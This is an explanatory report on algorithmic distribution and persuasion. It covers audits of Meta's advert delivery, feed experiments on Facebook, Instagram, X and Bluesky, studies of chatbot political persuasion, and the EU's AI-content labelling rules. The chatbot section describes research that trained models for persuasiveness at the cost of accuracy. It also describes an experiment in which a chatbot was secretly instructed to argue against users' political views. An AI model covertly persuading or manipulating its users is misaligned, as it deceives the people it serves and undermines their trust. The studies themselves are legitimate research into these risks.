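Outside auditors can show that a skew exists, but they have trouble showing much more because they don't see the bids, predictions or prices. Their tests are small and short, and they depend on public records like North Carolina's to build audiences. In the VRS tests, the two copies of each advert had to run on separate audiences to avoid competing with each other, so rival advertisers may have affected one copy more than the other.

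Meta's privacy measures also make it harder for outsiders to check its results. The company adds random noise to the counts that the VRS uses and to those it sends to Guidehouse, and it hasn't disclosed how much. If an outsider's measurements disagree with Meta's, the noise could always be the reason. Meta says the noise prevents anyone from working out an individual's estimated race. Imana and colleagues question whether the noise is needed, because the estimation method is public and anyone who knows a person's surname and zip code can already apply it.

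Guidehouse had Meta's totals but ran no tests, and the university researchers who did run tests couldn't see those totals. Imana and colleagues recommend giving official reviewers access to the totals and the means to run tests. A reviewer could then buy a few hundred test adverts and compare Meta's records of them with what the advertiser's account showed, to check whether the company's figures were reliable before using them to judge compliance.

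## Facebook, Instagram and X: experiments that changed the feed

Audits of Meta's adverts measured who saw which adverts, but they couldn't show whether seeing them changed anyone's mind. To test that, researchers divide users at random, change the feed for one group and later ask everyone the same questions. Several teams have now run such experiments on political views. They changed which posts people saw and in what order, without rewriting any, so any difference between the groups beyond chance comes from distribution.

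The best-known experiments took place on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US presidential election. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave a random group of users a reverse-chronological feed, which shows the newest posts first, and left the others on the default algorithms for three months. About 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users took part, according to Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023), an article from Guess's university. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, a paper on a sister experiment that removed political adverts, acknowledges that Meta's researchers worked on the project and that Meta paid for it. The academics chose the questions. Meta could refuse a proposal only on legal, privacy or practical grounds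 and couldn't censor the findings.

People given the chronological feed spent much less time on both platforms. They saw more political content and more from untrustworthy sources, but on Facebook they also saw less uncivil content and more posts from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. Guess and colleagues found no significant change in political knowledge, disagreement over policy or affective polarization, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other one.

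Other experiments in the project had similar results. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023), Nyhan and colleagues reduced the content that 23,377 Facebook users saw from politically like-minded sources by about a third. None of eight measures of attitudes, including belief in false claims, changed detectably. The experiment in *Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* cut content from untrustworthy sources by about 70%, again without measurable effects, even among people who had been seeing a lot of it. Removing reshared posts, however, left people knowing less about the news, because trustworthy sources supplied more of the reshared content than untrustworthy ones did.

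In UT Austin's *First findings shed light on role of social media algorithms* (2023), the project's academic leaders, Natalie Stroud and Joshua Tucker, suggested several reasons for the lack of change. Three months may be too short, people may have used the platforms for too long already, or they may get enough information elsewhere. Neil Malhotra, one of Guess's co-authors, adds in Stanford Graduate School of Business' *A Surprising Discovery About Facebook's Role in Driving Polarization* that people who find their feed dull do other things, such as watching cable television, which can be just as polarizing.

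### Meta changed its algorithm during the study

Meta changed the default feed while the experiment ran. It introduced 63 "break-glass" measures, temporary emergency changes meant to limit the spread of false claims about voter fraud. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Guess and colleagues didn't report these measures, which altered the control group's feed.

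Guess and colleagues found that untrustworthy content made up a 40.9% smaller share of Facebook's default feed than of its chronological feed. Bagchi and colleagues used a separate Meta dataset to track views of news from over a thousand outlets, and found that untrustworthy outlets' share of views fell by about 24% during a period that overlapped with the experiment.

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. If the share in the chronological feed is set at 100, the share in the default feed was about 59. If the emergency measures lowered the default figure by 24% throughout the study and didn't affect the chronological feed, the default figure without them would have been 59 ÷ 0.76, or about 78. The gap would shrink from 41% to 22%, but the default feed would still have the smaller share. The real correction could be larger or smaller, because the two teams defined "untrustworthy"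 differently, the periods didn't match exactly and a surge in election misinformation may have affected the 24% figure.

The criticism is less damaging to the result on attitudes. People with the chronological feed saw considerably more untrustworthy content than the control group, but their attitudes still didn't change detectably. However, if Meta had temporarily made its default feed less harmful, the comparison could have missed harm that the usual feed causes.

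Guess and colleagues replied in a letter that accompanied the criticism in *Science*, Courthouse News reported. Their original paper had said that the results might have been different under another ranking system, and Malhotra says the research applies only to the algorithms of autumn 2020. That limit is reasonable, but it doesn't tell readers that the algorithm changed partway through the study. Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, told the journal's editor that Facebook had announced the change publicly but that the researchers hadn't discussed it much.

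Critics have since questioned the partnership itself. *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer*, a response to two of the Facebook study's authors, objects that academics in such projects rely on the company's own data and categories. Bagchi and colleagues point out that researchers register their plans before an experiment but platforms don't register changes to their algorithms, so a company that knew it was being studied could adjust its feed to look better. They don't show that Meta did this.

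### Switching X's algorithm on and off

The Meta experiments could only take the algorithm away from people who already had it. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested both turning the algorithm on and turning it off in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In 2023, X (formerly Twitter) let users choose between a "For you" feed, which an algorithm selects and orders, and a chronological "Following" feed. Users could switch feeds in their ordinary settings, so the researchers didn't need the company's help.

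The researchers recruited active US users through the polling firm YouGov and asked which feed they already used. They then randomly assigned each person to the algorithmic or chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. Of the 4,965 people who completed the study, 3,759 (about 76%) had used the algorithmic feed before it, which was the default, and 1,206 (24%) had used the chronological feed.

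| | Chronological throughout | Chronological, then algorithm | Algorithm throughout | Algorithm, then chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares Republican policy priorities | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Calls the Trump investigations unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Doesn't view Volodymyr Zelensky positively | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Follows a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

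Switching the algorithm on moved people's views to the right. People who switched were 4.7 percentage points more likely than those who stayed on the chronological feed to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime. The 95% confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, was 0.7 to 8.7 points. The people who switched were also 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 10.2).

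A shift of 5.5 points is about one person in 18, with an interval from one in 125 to one in 10. The evidence is firmer for Gauthier and colleagues' index, which combines every question about policy and current events. It rose by 0.12 standard deviations (a measure of how much people's answers vary), with an interval from 0.04 to 0.21. The effect is small, but it appeared within seven weeks, and X has tens of millions of American users.

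Switching the algorithm on did not change party loyalty or affective polarization. Its estimated effect on an index combining the two was −0.004 standard deviations. People apparently shifted their views on current issues without changing party or becoming more hostile to the other side.

Switching the algorithm off had almost no effect. Support for Republican priorities rose by 0.9 points, and the share who objected to the Trump investigations fell by 1 point, both well within what chance could produce. This agrees with the Meta result, which also came from removing the algorithm.

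The difference between switching the algorithmic feed on and switching it off is fairly convincing for political views as a whole, but not for every question. Luck could explain the difference, since the group that started on the chronological feed was much smaller. If switching off simply reversed the effect of switching on, the two effects would add up to zero, which can be roughly checked against the published figures. On the overall index they add up to 0.14 standard deviations, nearly three times the standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation. On the Trump question alone they add up to 4.5 points, about 1.6 times the standard error, and chance would produce a gap that large about one time in ten.

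### The accounts people keep following

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts that people follow. Several hundred participants installed a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts they would see in the algorithmic feed and in the chronological feed. The algorithm showed conservative posts about 20% more often than the chronological feed did, and liberal posts about 3% more often. It showed posts by political activists 27% more often and posts by news organisations 58% less often.

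People who switched the algorithm on also began to follow more conservative activists. Following an account also puts its posts in the chronological feed. The researchers found that these users' chronological feeds would now contain 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. Someone who then turned the algorithm off would keep seeing posts from many of the accounts they had found through it.

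This would explain why three columns of the table are so similar, and only the people who stayed on the chronological feed throughout differ. Those who switched to the algorithm for seven weeks ended up close to those who had used it all along, and those who gave it up did not change.

The explanation is plausible but incomplete. Nobody in the experiment switched the algorithm on and then off again, so the researchers didn't observe the lasting effect directly in the same people. Those who started on the chronological feed had also chosen it, and they were slightly older, better educated and more interested in news than the other participants. Adjusting for such traits didn't remove the asymmetry, but other traits, such as a desire for control, could affect both a person's choice of feed and their reaction to a new one.

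The experiment also does not show that X set out to promote conservatives. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), a collection of expert reactions, the data scientist Walter Quattrociocchi argues that the algorithm promotes whatever attracts attention, which happened to be conservative content in the US at the time. Gauthier and colleagues cite research that found Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing content long before Elon Musk bought the company. The shift in political views seems to have occurred mainly among Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views barely changed, but the sample was too small to be sure.

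### Reordering posts without the platform's help

Switching between two feeds changes many things at once, so it is hard to tell which ones matter. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed one kind of content instead in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, which *Science* published in 2025. Their browser extension intercepted X's algorithmic feed as it loaded and sent it to a server, where a large language model looked for eight signs of hostile or antidemocratic politics, including support for violence, opposition to cooperation between parties and partisan animosity. A political post with at least four of these signs counted as hostile.

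The experiment lasted ten days in the summer of 2024, with an unaltered feed for the first three. One part, with 727 participants, pushed hostile posts far down the feed for the treated group. The other, with 529, inserted extra ones that other participants had received. Each had its own control group. Afterwards, people rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm):

- Seeing fewer hostile posts made people 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.15 to 4.06.
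- Seeing more of them made people 2.48 degrees colder, with an interval from 0.17 to 4.79.

Piccardi and colleagues compare each change to about three years of the long-term rise in hostility between American parties. The comparison makes two degrees sound impressive without showing that a week's change would last for years. Anger and sadness also changed while people were scrolling, by about four to five points out of 100, but those changes had disappeared by the final survey. It is hard to explain why the effects were about the same size in both halves of the experiment when exposure to hostile posts fell by 91% in the first and rose by only 23% in the second. The added posts may have been more powerful, or the intervals may be too wide to reveal a real difference.

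*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) used the same technique on a larger scale. It tested five ranking methods, three of which came from a competition among researchers, on Facebook, Reddit and X at once. The experiment ran from September 2024 to February 2025 and included 9,386 people, 2,729 of whom kept the ordinary feeds. The last column of the table gives the change in affective polarization in standard deviations.

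| Method | What it did | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved posts and comments up if they showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved insults and moral outrage down | −0.042 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that defied stereotypes, such as liberals taking conservative positions | Not significant |
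| Diverse Approval | Replaced posts on political and social issues with ones that a language model expected both parties to value | Not significant |
| Add News | Inserted posts from 95 credible news sources of varied political leanings | −0.044 |

All five estimates pointed towards less polarization. Together they gave a reduction of 0.027 standard deviations, and the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other shrank by about 1.5 degrees. Stray and colleagues call this similar to Piccardi's 2.1 degrees, but that figure is the change in warmth towards the other party alone. Part of the narrowing in Stray's study came from people cooling towards their own side, so feelings towards opponents improved by less than 1.5 degrees.

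Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, 9,386 kept it for a week and only 3,739 answered the final survey. Stray and colleagues found no sign that people dropped out of some groups more than others, which would have been the main worry. The extension worked only on desktop computers, so participants still saw the usual feeds on their phones, which probably made the effects smaller.

Platforms often have a commercial reason to resist such changes, but these had little effect on how long people spent on them. People spent 22 fewer seconds a day on Facebook, 12 fewer on Reddit and 19 more on X. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in use either. Users in Stray's experiment did report slightly worse experiences, mainly with Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. Add News was also among the best methods for reducing polarization.

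### Why the results differ

The X and Meta results conflict less than they seem to. In both cases, taking the algorithm away from people who were used to it didn't change their politics. Only Gauthier and colleagues tested giving it to people who weren't using it. Stroud and Tucker's suggestion that the platforms had been around for too long fits this well, since most people in the 2020 study had probably already chosen their friends and pages with the algorithm's help.

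Results also depend on which outcome researchers measure, since views on a current war or a criminal case can move in seven weeks, while party loyalty takes longer. Affective polarization didn't change when researchers switched whole feeds on Facebook, Instagram or X, but it did when they targeted particular kinds of post. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain said that Piccardi's study directly challenges the Meta result. The study does challenge the idea that feeds can't affect polarization, but Guess and colleagues hadn't tested removing hostile posts alone. Their chronological feed showed people more untrustworthy content and less incivility, and the effects of these two changes could have cancelled each other out.

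Switching to a chronological feed can also have opposite effects on different platforms. It increased the amount of political content on Facebook in 2020, but on X in 2023 the algorithmic feed had more. The algorithmic feed also had more on Bluesky, a smaller network that lets outsiders build their own feeds. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes an experiment there with 2,000 users over the eight weeks around the 2024 election. After the election, people whose feed favoured engaging posts saw 57.3% more political posts than people with a chronological feed, according to Kellogg Insight's *Can we take the doom out of scrolling*. They came to see their network as more hostile to the other party, but they didn't post, like or share differently.

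Platforms also change from year to year. Facebook had reduced the priority of news in 2018, and *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) reports that news became less visible again after the election study. A finding about Facebook's feed in 2020 may be weak evidence about its feed now.

The length of the experiments at most partly explains why their results differ. If time were the main factor, the longest studies should show the largest effects, but Piccardi and colleagues found an effect after one week, Guess and colleagues found none after three months, and Stray and colleagues found a small one after several months.

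Each team's research method limited what it could change. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues, 2026) compares three methods. Partnerships with companies are rare and require the company's permission. Browser extensions need no permission but change only what a user sees on one device. Open networks such as Bluesky let researchers replace the ranking system, but Bluesky's users lean left and aren't typical of social media users as a whole.

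### What a chronological feed can't show

Comparing an algorithmic feed with a chronological one shows how the algorithm affects one person while everyone else's feed stays the same, but not what would happen if the platform dropped the algorithm. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli and colleagues point out that ranking also affects what people write. If angry posts reach more readers, politicians and journalists have a reason to write angrier ones, which then appear in chronological feeds too. Both groups in an experiment would see these posts, so the comparison would miss the harm.

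Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello (2026), in *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement*, tried to estimate the wider effect with a simulation. They modelled how Italian Twitter users retweeted politicians and news outlets between 2018 and 2022, then gave every simulated user a chronological feed. In every simulated month, users spread their attention over more accounts, and the audiences of different political camps overlapped more. An experiment on individuals couldn't detect this because it is a property of the whole network.

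But the model leaves out two of the effects that matter most here. It treats the politicians' and outlets' posts as fixed, even when the ranking changes. It also assumes that users never retweet an account they didn't retweet the month before. In the X experiment, the algorithm seemed to have its lasting effect by helping users discover new accounts.

### What an opt-out can undo

Regulators who want to limit the influence of algorithms often let users turn them off. EU law, for example, requires the largest platforms to offer a feed that doesn't rely on profiling. The X experiment suggests that the timing of this choice matters. When people who have used the algorithm for years opt out, the order of posts changes and the recommendations disappear, but they still follow the same accounts. Gauthier and colleagues saw no change in such people's political views after seven weeks.

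An opt-out probably helps people more if they use it early, before the algorithm has influenced whom they follow. This is a guess, since nobody has run the experiment on new users, and some of X's chronological users had probably tried the algorithm before. If it's right, asking people to choose a feed when they join is better than hiding the choice in a menu. Platforms also shouldn't quietly move people back to the default, because it was the people who had opted out whose views changed when the algorithm was turned on.

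Platforms could also make leaving more effective by listing the accounts a user followed through recommendations and offering to remove them. Most people might keep them all because they have grown to like them, which would make it difficult to separate the algorithm's influence from their own taste.

The alternative feed also has to be worth choosing. On Facebook in 2020, the chronological feed contained more untrustworthy content than the default one. The Bluesky experiment included a third feed that limited the influence of extreme and very frequent posters. It showed people less toxic content than the engagement-based feed, and after the election they said they enjoyed Bluesky more. A rule that guarantees only a chronological option wouldn't require platforms to offer such a feed.

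## Chatbots and political adverts: does the message or the reach persuade?

Some of the feed experiments shifted people's views without changing the wording of any post, which might suggest that distribution matters more than wording. Chatbots are a good test of this idea because their influence depends on what they write to one person at a time. A political advert says very little, but a campaign can show it to millions of people.

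A simple formula allows a comparison between the two:

Total persuasion = people reached × average effect per person

Suppose an advert reaches 1,000,000 people and changes the minds of 0.1% of them, which is 1,000 people. A chatbot that changes the minds of 4% of its users is 40 times as persuasive per person. But if only 20,000 people use it, it changes 800 minds, and it would need 25,000 users to match the advert.

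The two numbers in the formula aren't independent, because the average effect depends on the audience as well as the message. An advert that reaches a million committed supporters can change hardly any minds. The "effect" can also mean a few points on an attitude scale, a stated intention or an actual vote, and these aren't interchangeable.

### What makes a chatbot more persuasive

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran the largest study of the effect per person, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. They had 76,977 UK adults talk with one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement with a political position before and after, and the researchers compared them with a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

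| Change to the chatbot | Extra persuasion, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Training openly available models to pick the most persuasive replies | 2.32 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Using ten times as much computation to train the original model | 1.59 |
| Giving the model information about the person | 0.43 |

Training for persuasion made a model up to 51% more persuasive, and a better prompt made it up to 27% more persuasive. The successful training method used a second model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would change the person's mind most, and the chatbot sent that one. Feeds rank posts in much the same way. This training helped commercial models less, raising their persuasiveness by about 0.6 points. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

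Hackenburg and colleagues found that personal information made chatbots only slightly more persuasive. The gain is probably real (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64 points), but it is only about 5% of the 8.34 points that a model achieved with a basic prompt. The researchers tried three ways of using the information, including training on people's age, gender and politics, and none added more than one point.

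The experiment tested message tailoring by comparing how well a chatbot persuaded people when it had their personal details and when it didn't. It can't show which people a campaign should spend its money on, because everyone in it had already agreed to take part and was randomly assigned to the tailored or untailored version. The untailored chatbot could also respond to whatever people wrote, so the 0.43 points measure only the benefit of knowing something about them beforehand.

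### Do other studies find more?

Much larger figures for tailoring circulate, but at least one may not isolate its effect. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) cites research by Salvi and colleagues as evidence that personal data raises the odds of persuasion by 81.2%, which would turn an even chance into 64%. According to *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), however, Salvi and colleagues compared human debaters with GPT-4 equipped with demographic information. GPT-4 might have won partly because it was the better debater, even without the information.

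In a more direct comparison, Matz and colleagues found across four studies that ChatGPT's messages worked better when they matched people's psychological profiles, according to *LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025).

Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, tested whether tailored appeals raise donations of real money. In two experiments with about 650 people each, participants read appeals for six cancer charities and could then divide a ten-cent bonus between themselves and the charities. Tailoring the appeals to age, gender, politics and religiosity raised donations in the second experiment but not in the first. In the first, appeals tailored to the wrong traits did worse, so tailoring could hurt a campaign that guesses people's traits badly.

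Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found no clear gain from tailoring. They ran two experiments with about 3,700 Americans, one on immigration and one on teachers' political views in the classroom. GPT-4's messages moved opinions by roughly 2.5 to 4 points whether or not it had tailored them. The experiments could reliably detect a difference of two points or more, so they would probably have missed a gain of 0.43. The result is compatible with Hackenburg's, and both make a large benefit from political tailoring unlikely.

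Hackenburg and colleagues found that talking with a chatbot was 41–52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message written by the same model, but Argyle and colleagues found no clear advantage for conversation.

### Chatbots in three elections

In a 2025 *Nature* paper, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested chatbots that each argued to voters for one of the two main candidates in the 2024 US presidential election, the 2025 Canadian federal election or the 2025 Polish presidential election.

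About 2,300 Americans took part in a study of whether chatbots can sway voters. According to Waldron (2026), in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points towards Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale, about four times the effect of traditional adverts tested in 2016 and 2020. Likely Harris voters moved 1.51 points towards Trump, although Czarnek gives the figure as 2.3 points in Science in Poland's *AI chatbots can sway voters more than traditional political ads*. Among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, chatbots shifted opposing voters' attitudes and voting intentions by about 10 points. Stopping the chatbot from using facts cut the effect by more than half in Canada and by 78% in Poland.

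These are big effects for a presidential election, but they don't translate directly into votes. An American who moves from 20 to 24 on the scale still prefers the same candidate. The participants had also agreed to the conversation, and Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) points out that they knew the AI would try to persuade them. David Rand, a senior author of the research, adds that a chatbot can persuade only people who engage with it.

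### The price of a conversation

Political scientists sometimes divide persuasion into two steps: receiving a message and accepting it. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) studied both in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*. Their survey experiments, with 10,417 people, found chatbots about as persuasive as real campaign videos when participants had to engage with one or the other. They then tried to recruit people to talk to a chatbot and estimated what both steps together would cost for each person whose view on a policy changed.

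| Method | Cost per person reached | Assumed lasting effect | Cost per person persuaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advert that viewers can't skip | $0.05 | 0.05% | $100 |
| Chatbot, advertised on Meta's platforms | $3.68 | 5% | $74 |
| Chatbot, advertised on Meta's platforms with a $1 reward | $2.64 | 5% | $53 |
| Chatbot, through the paid survey site Prolific | $2.39 | 5% | $48 |

The chatbot looks cheaper than the advert only because of an assumption about the advert. Chen and colleagues asked 12 experts how much of the advert's effect in a survey would remain in ordinary life. The median answer was 14% and the lowest was 1%. Chen and colleagues used the lowest, but left the chatbot's effect at its full survey value. With the median answer, the advert would persuade 0.7% of viewers at a cost of about $7 per person persuaded, far less than for any of the chatbots. They acknowledge that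 the comparison could favour the chatbot.

Reach is a bigger obstacle than price. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advert offering a dollar, only 73 (less than 1%) wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. Prolific has around 110,000 active users in the US, so persuading 5% of them would change 5,500 minds. YouTube estimated that a month of adverts could reach 42 million people, which would change 21,000 minds even at the pessimistic rate of 0.05%.

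Newer chatbots are more persuasive. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, found that models from 2025 raised support for an immigration policy by 20.3 points on average, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video. The advice to use facts does not hold for every model, since an instruction to do so made Claude more persuasive but cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 points to 11.0. Greater persuasiveness does not make people more willing to start a conversation with a chatbot.

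### A chatbot that people already use

A company with a popular chatbot could try to persuade its existing users, without recruiting anyone, by quietly instructing the chatbot to argue for a policy whenever the subject came up. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a chatbot service to test this and paid 3,160 people to use it. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued, when it could do so naturally, against each person's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone). Another group used an ordinary chatbot during that time, then had a single conversation with one that openly tried to change their minds.

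The eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the one open conversation moved them by 0.36. In a vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, those effects would be shifts of about 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

Part of the explanation is reach. The hidden persuader raised basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, and after five weeks about two-thirds of its users had not encountered the subject. Velez and colleagues then added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. The share of users who had encountered the subject almost doubled in three weeks, though 40% never did. Both additions changed distribution, since they altered what the service showed people and left the chatbot's instructions alone.

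But reach explains the smaller part of the gap. Using the hidden persuader raised the share of people who heard its argument by 51 percentage points. Dividing the overall effect by that share gives the effect on those who heard it:

0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations

If everyone had heard the hidden argument, its effect would have roughly doubled, but the open conversation would still have been about five times as persuasive. The chatbot also said much more about basic income in the open conversations, where the sentences naming the policy typically totalled 212 words, compared with 54 in the hidden ones. Timing probably matters too, because people answered the final questions immediately after the open conversation, while some had last heard the hidden argument weeks earlier. Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36–42% of a conversation's effect remained after a month.

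A company could make its chatbot argue harder or more often, but users might notice. Even with this restrained version, users rated the service as more biased and were less willing to keep using it. Politics also rarely comes up in ordinary use. Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic, Claude's developer, showing that only about 0.5% of US conversations with Claude in late September 2026 concerned elections or voting.

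### Taking political adverts away

Political adverts can reach people who haven't brought up politics. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* reports an experiment in which Meta removed political adverts from some people's feeds for the six weeks before the 2020 US election. The experiment included 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users. Meta removed all political adverts for some users, but for another group on Facebook it removed only those that advertisers had targeted using their own data, such as lists of supporters or website visitors.

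Neither change had a detectable effect on political knowledge, polarization, turnout or opinions of the candidates. The average Facebook user in the control group saw 23 political adverts a week, but the adverts mostly reached people who already agreed with them. Democrats saw mainly Democratic adverts, Republicans saw mainly Republican ones, and independents saw the fewest. Of the presidential adverts on Facebook, 46% asked for donations and only 26% tried to persuade. Campaigns were using their control over distribution more to raise money than to persuade, so the experiment is a weak test of what adverts could do if aimed at undecided voters.

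The result for votes is less certain than "no detectable effect" suggests. The best estimate is that Facebook's political adverts gained each party 20 net votes per thousand of its own supporters, counting a person who switches from one candidate to the other as two votes. The 95% interval runs from a loss of 2 to a gain of 42, which includes zero but also effects that could decide a close election. Per dollar of campaign spending, the interval also includes returns well above an earlier estimate of six votes per $1,000 for television.

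Like the feed experiments, this one changed what individuals saw while the campaign continued around them. People without political adverts on Facebook could still see them on television or hear about them from friends. It is also hard to change anyone's mind in the last six weeks of a bitterly contested presidential race, and adverts might have more effect earlier or in a less prominent election.

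### Which version of the claim survives

The evidence supports the claim that choosing whom to reach usually matters more than tailoring the message to them. The claim that distribution matters more than wording is too broad, because "wording" can include how many facts a chatbot uses and whether it holds a full conversation, and both can change its effect considerably.

Suppose a campaign can afford to reach 100,000 of a million voters. One voter in ten is undecided, and the advert persuades 1% of the undecided voters who see it and nobody else. If the campaign picks its audience at random, it reaches 10,000 undecided voters and persuades 100. Tailoring that makes the advert 5% more effective, about the gain that Hackenburg and colleagues found, raises the total to 105. If the campaign instead showed the untailored advert to all 100,000 undecided voters, it would persuade 1,000. No real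 campaign could identify them perfectly, but even a mediocre selection would persuade more people than tailoring the advert for a random audience.

It is still unclear whether any of this changes many votes. The chatbot studies measured attitudes and intentions, mostly among survey participants, and the advert experiment's results were consistent with either a useful gain or none.

The difference between message and reach also affects what outsiders can check. Velez and colleagues suggest that auditors could regularly ask a chatbot the same questions to see whether its answers had become more political. This could reveal that a company had changed the chatbot's instructions, but not how many users had seen the new argument or who they were.

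## Labels on AI-generated content in the EU, China and the United States

Governments mostly oversee AI-generated content by requiring labels. Some labels are visible, like an icon in the corner of a video, and others are embedded in the file for software to read. The EU, China and many US states have such rules, but they differ on who must comply. China also has separate rules for recommender systems, which allows a comparison between what companies must disclose about making content and about distributing it.

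### Article 50 of the EU's AI Act

The AI Act is the EU's general law on AI, and its Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. It divides the work between providers, who develop an AI system and sell or offer it under their own name, and deployers, who use one professionally. OpenAI is the provider of ChatGPT, and an advertising agency that makes pictures with it is a deployer. The European Commission's *Article 50*, a web page with the current text, sets out these duties among others:

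- Providers must make sure people know when they are dealing directly with an AI system, unless it is obvious.
- Providers must mark generated audio, images, video and text in a form that software can read, so that others can detect it.
- Deployers must disclose that a deepfake is artificial.
- Deployers must disclose generated text that they publish to inform the public about matters of public interest.

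The legal definition of "deepfake" is broader than the usual meaning, a fake video of a real person, and also covers objects, places and events. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that the subject need only be something that could plausibly exist. Suppose the electrical firm advertises its apprenticeships in Dublin with a realistic generated picture of an apprentice who doesn't exist. If viewers would take it for a photograph, the firm probably has to label it. The hidden mark that the provider put in the file isn't enough, because viewers must be able to notice the disclosure without special tools by the time they first see the picture.

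The exemptions are considerable. Someone who makes a deepfake in a personal capacity and posts it on social media isn't a deployer, so they needn't disclose anything unless they regularly earn money this way. Works that are obviously artistic or satirical need only a disclosure that doesn't spoil them. Generated text needs no label if a person with relevant knowledge has reviewed its substance and someone holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. A spell-check doesn't count as review, but a campaign whose staff properly check an AI-written article could probably use this exemption.

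Providers don't have to mark the results of standard editing, such as minor cropping, but the boundary isn't always clear. *EU AI Act* (2026), a guide by the law firm Orrick, lists colourising a black-and-white photo as standard editing, but also lists black-and-white conversion among changes substantial enough to need a mark. The European Commission published its *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) on 20 July, less than two weeks before the duties began.

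*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), an amending law published in the Official Journal of the European Union, gave providers until 2 December 2026 to start marking the output of systems that were on the market before 2 August. The extension didn't apply to deployers, who have had to disclose deepfakes since August. National authorities do most of the enforcement, and fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover. It is too early to know how well companies are complying.

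A label would do very little for someone shown in a realistic intimate image made without their consent. The same amending law bans AI systems intended for making such images, also from 2 December. The ban extends to systems that foreseeably produce them and lack reasonable safeguards.

### Marks, watermarks and detectors

Article 50 doesn't specify a marking method. *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) provides one that companies can choose to adopt. According to Orrick's summary, providers who sign the code put two marks in most files. The first is metadata, a record attached to the file, with a digital signature that reveals tampering. The second is a watermark, a pattern in the content that people can't perceive. The watermark is partly a backup, because metadata is easy to remove, for example by taking a screenshot.

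Text in a chat window or on a web page has nowhere to store metadata, so it gets only a watermark. A text watermark typically works by making the model slightly more likely to use some words than others, and software needs a fairly long passage to detect the pattern. The code therefore exempts text under 200 tokens (roughly 150 English words), which includes most adverts and social media posts.

Signatories must also offer a free detector. IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry, points out that a fact-checker has to try each company's detector in turn. A negative result from Google's detector, for instance, doesn't rule out that another company's system made the picture. Signatories have until 2 February 2027 to build a shared way of directing people to the right detector. IPTC also says that no existing technique meets all four of the law's standards for marking, which must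 be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable.

By 18 November 2026, 266 organisations had signed at least one of the code's two sections, according to the European Commission (2026). The providers' section had 103 signatories, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Anthropic. TikTok, Midjourney and xAI weren't on the list. Companies that don't sign must still obey Article 50, but they have to prove in some other way that they do. Whether a company has signed is therefore only weak evidence of how well it behaves.

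### China's two sets of rules

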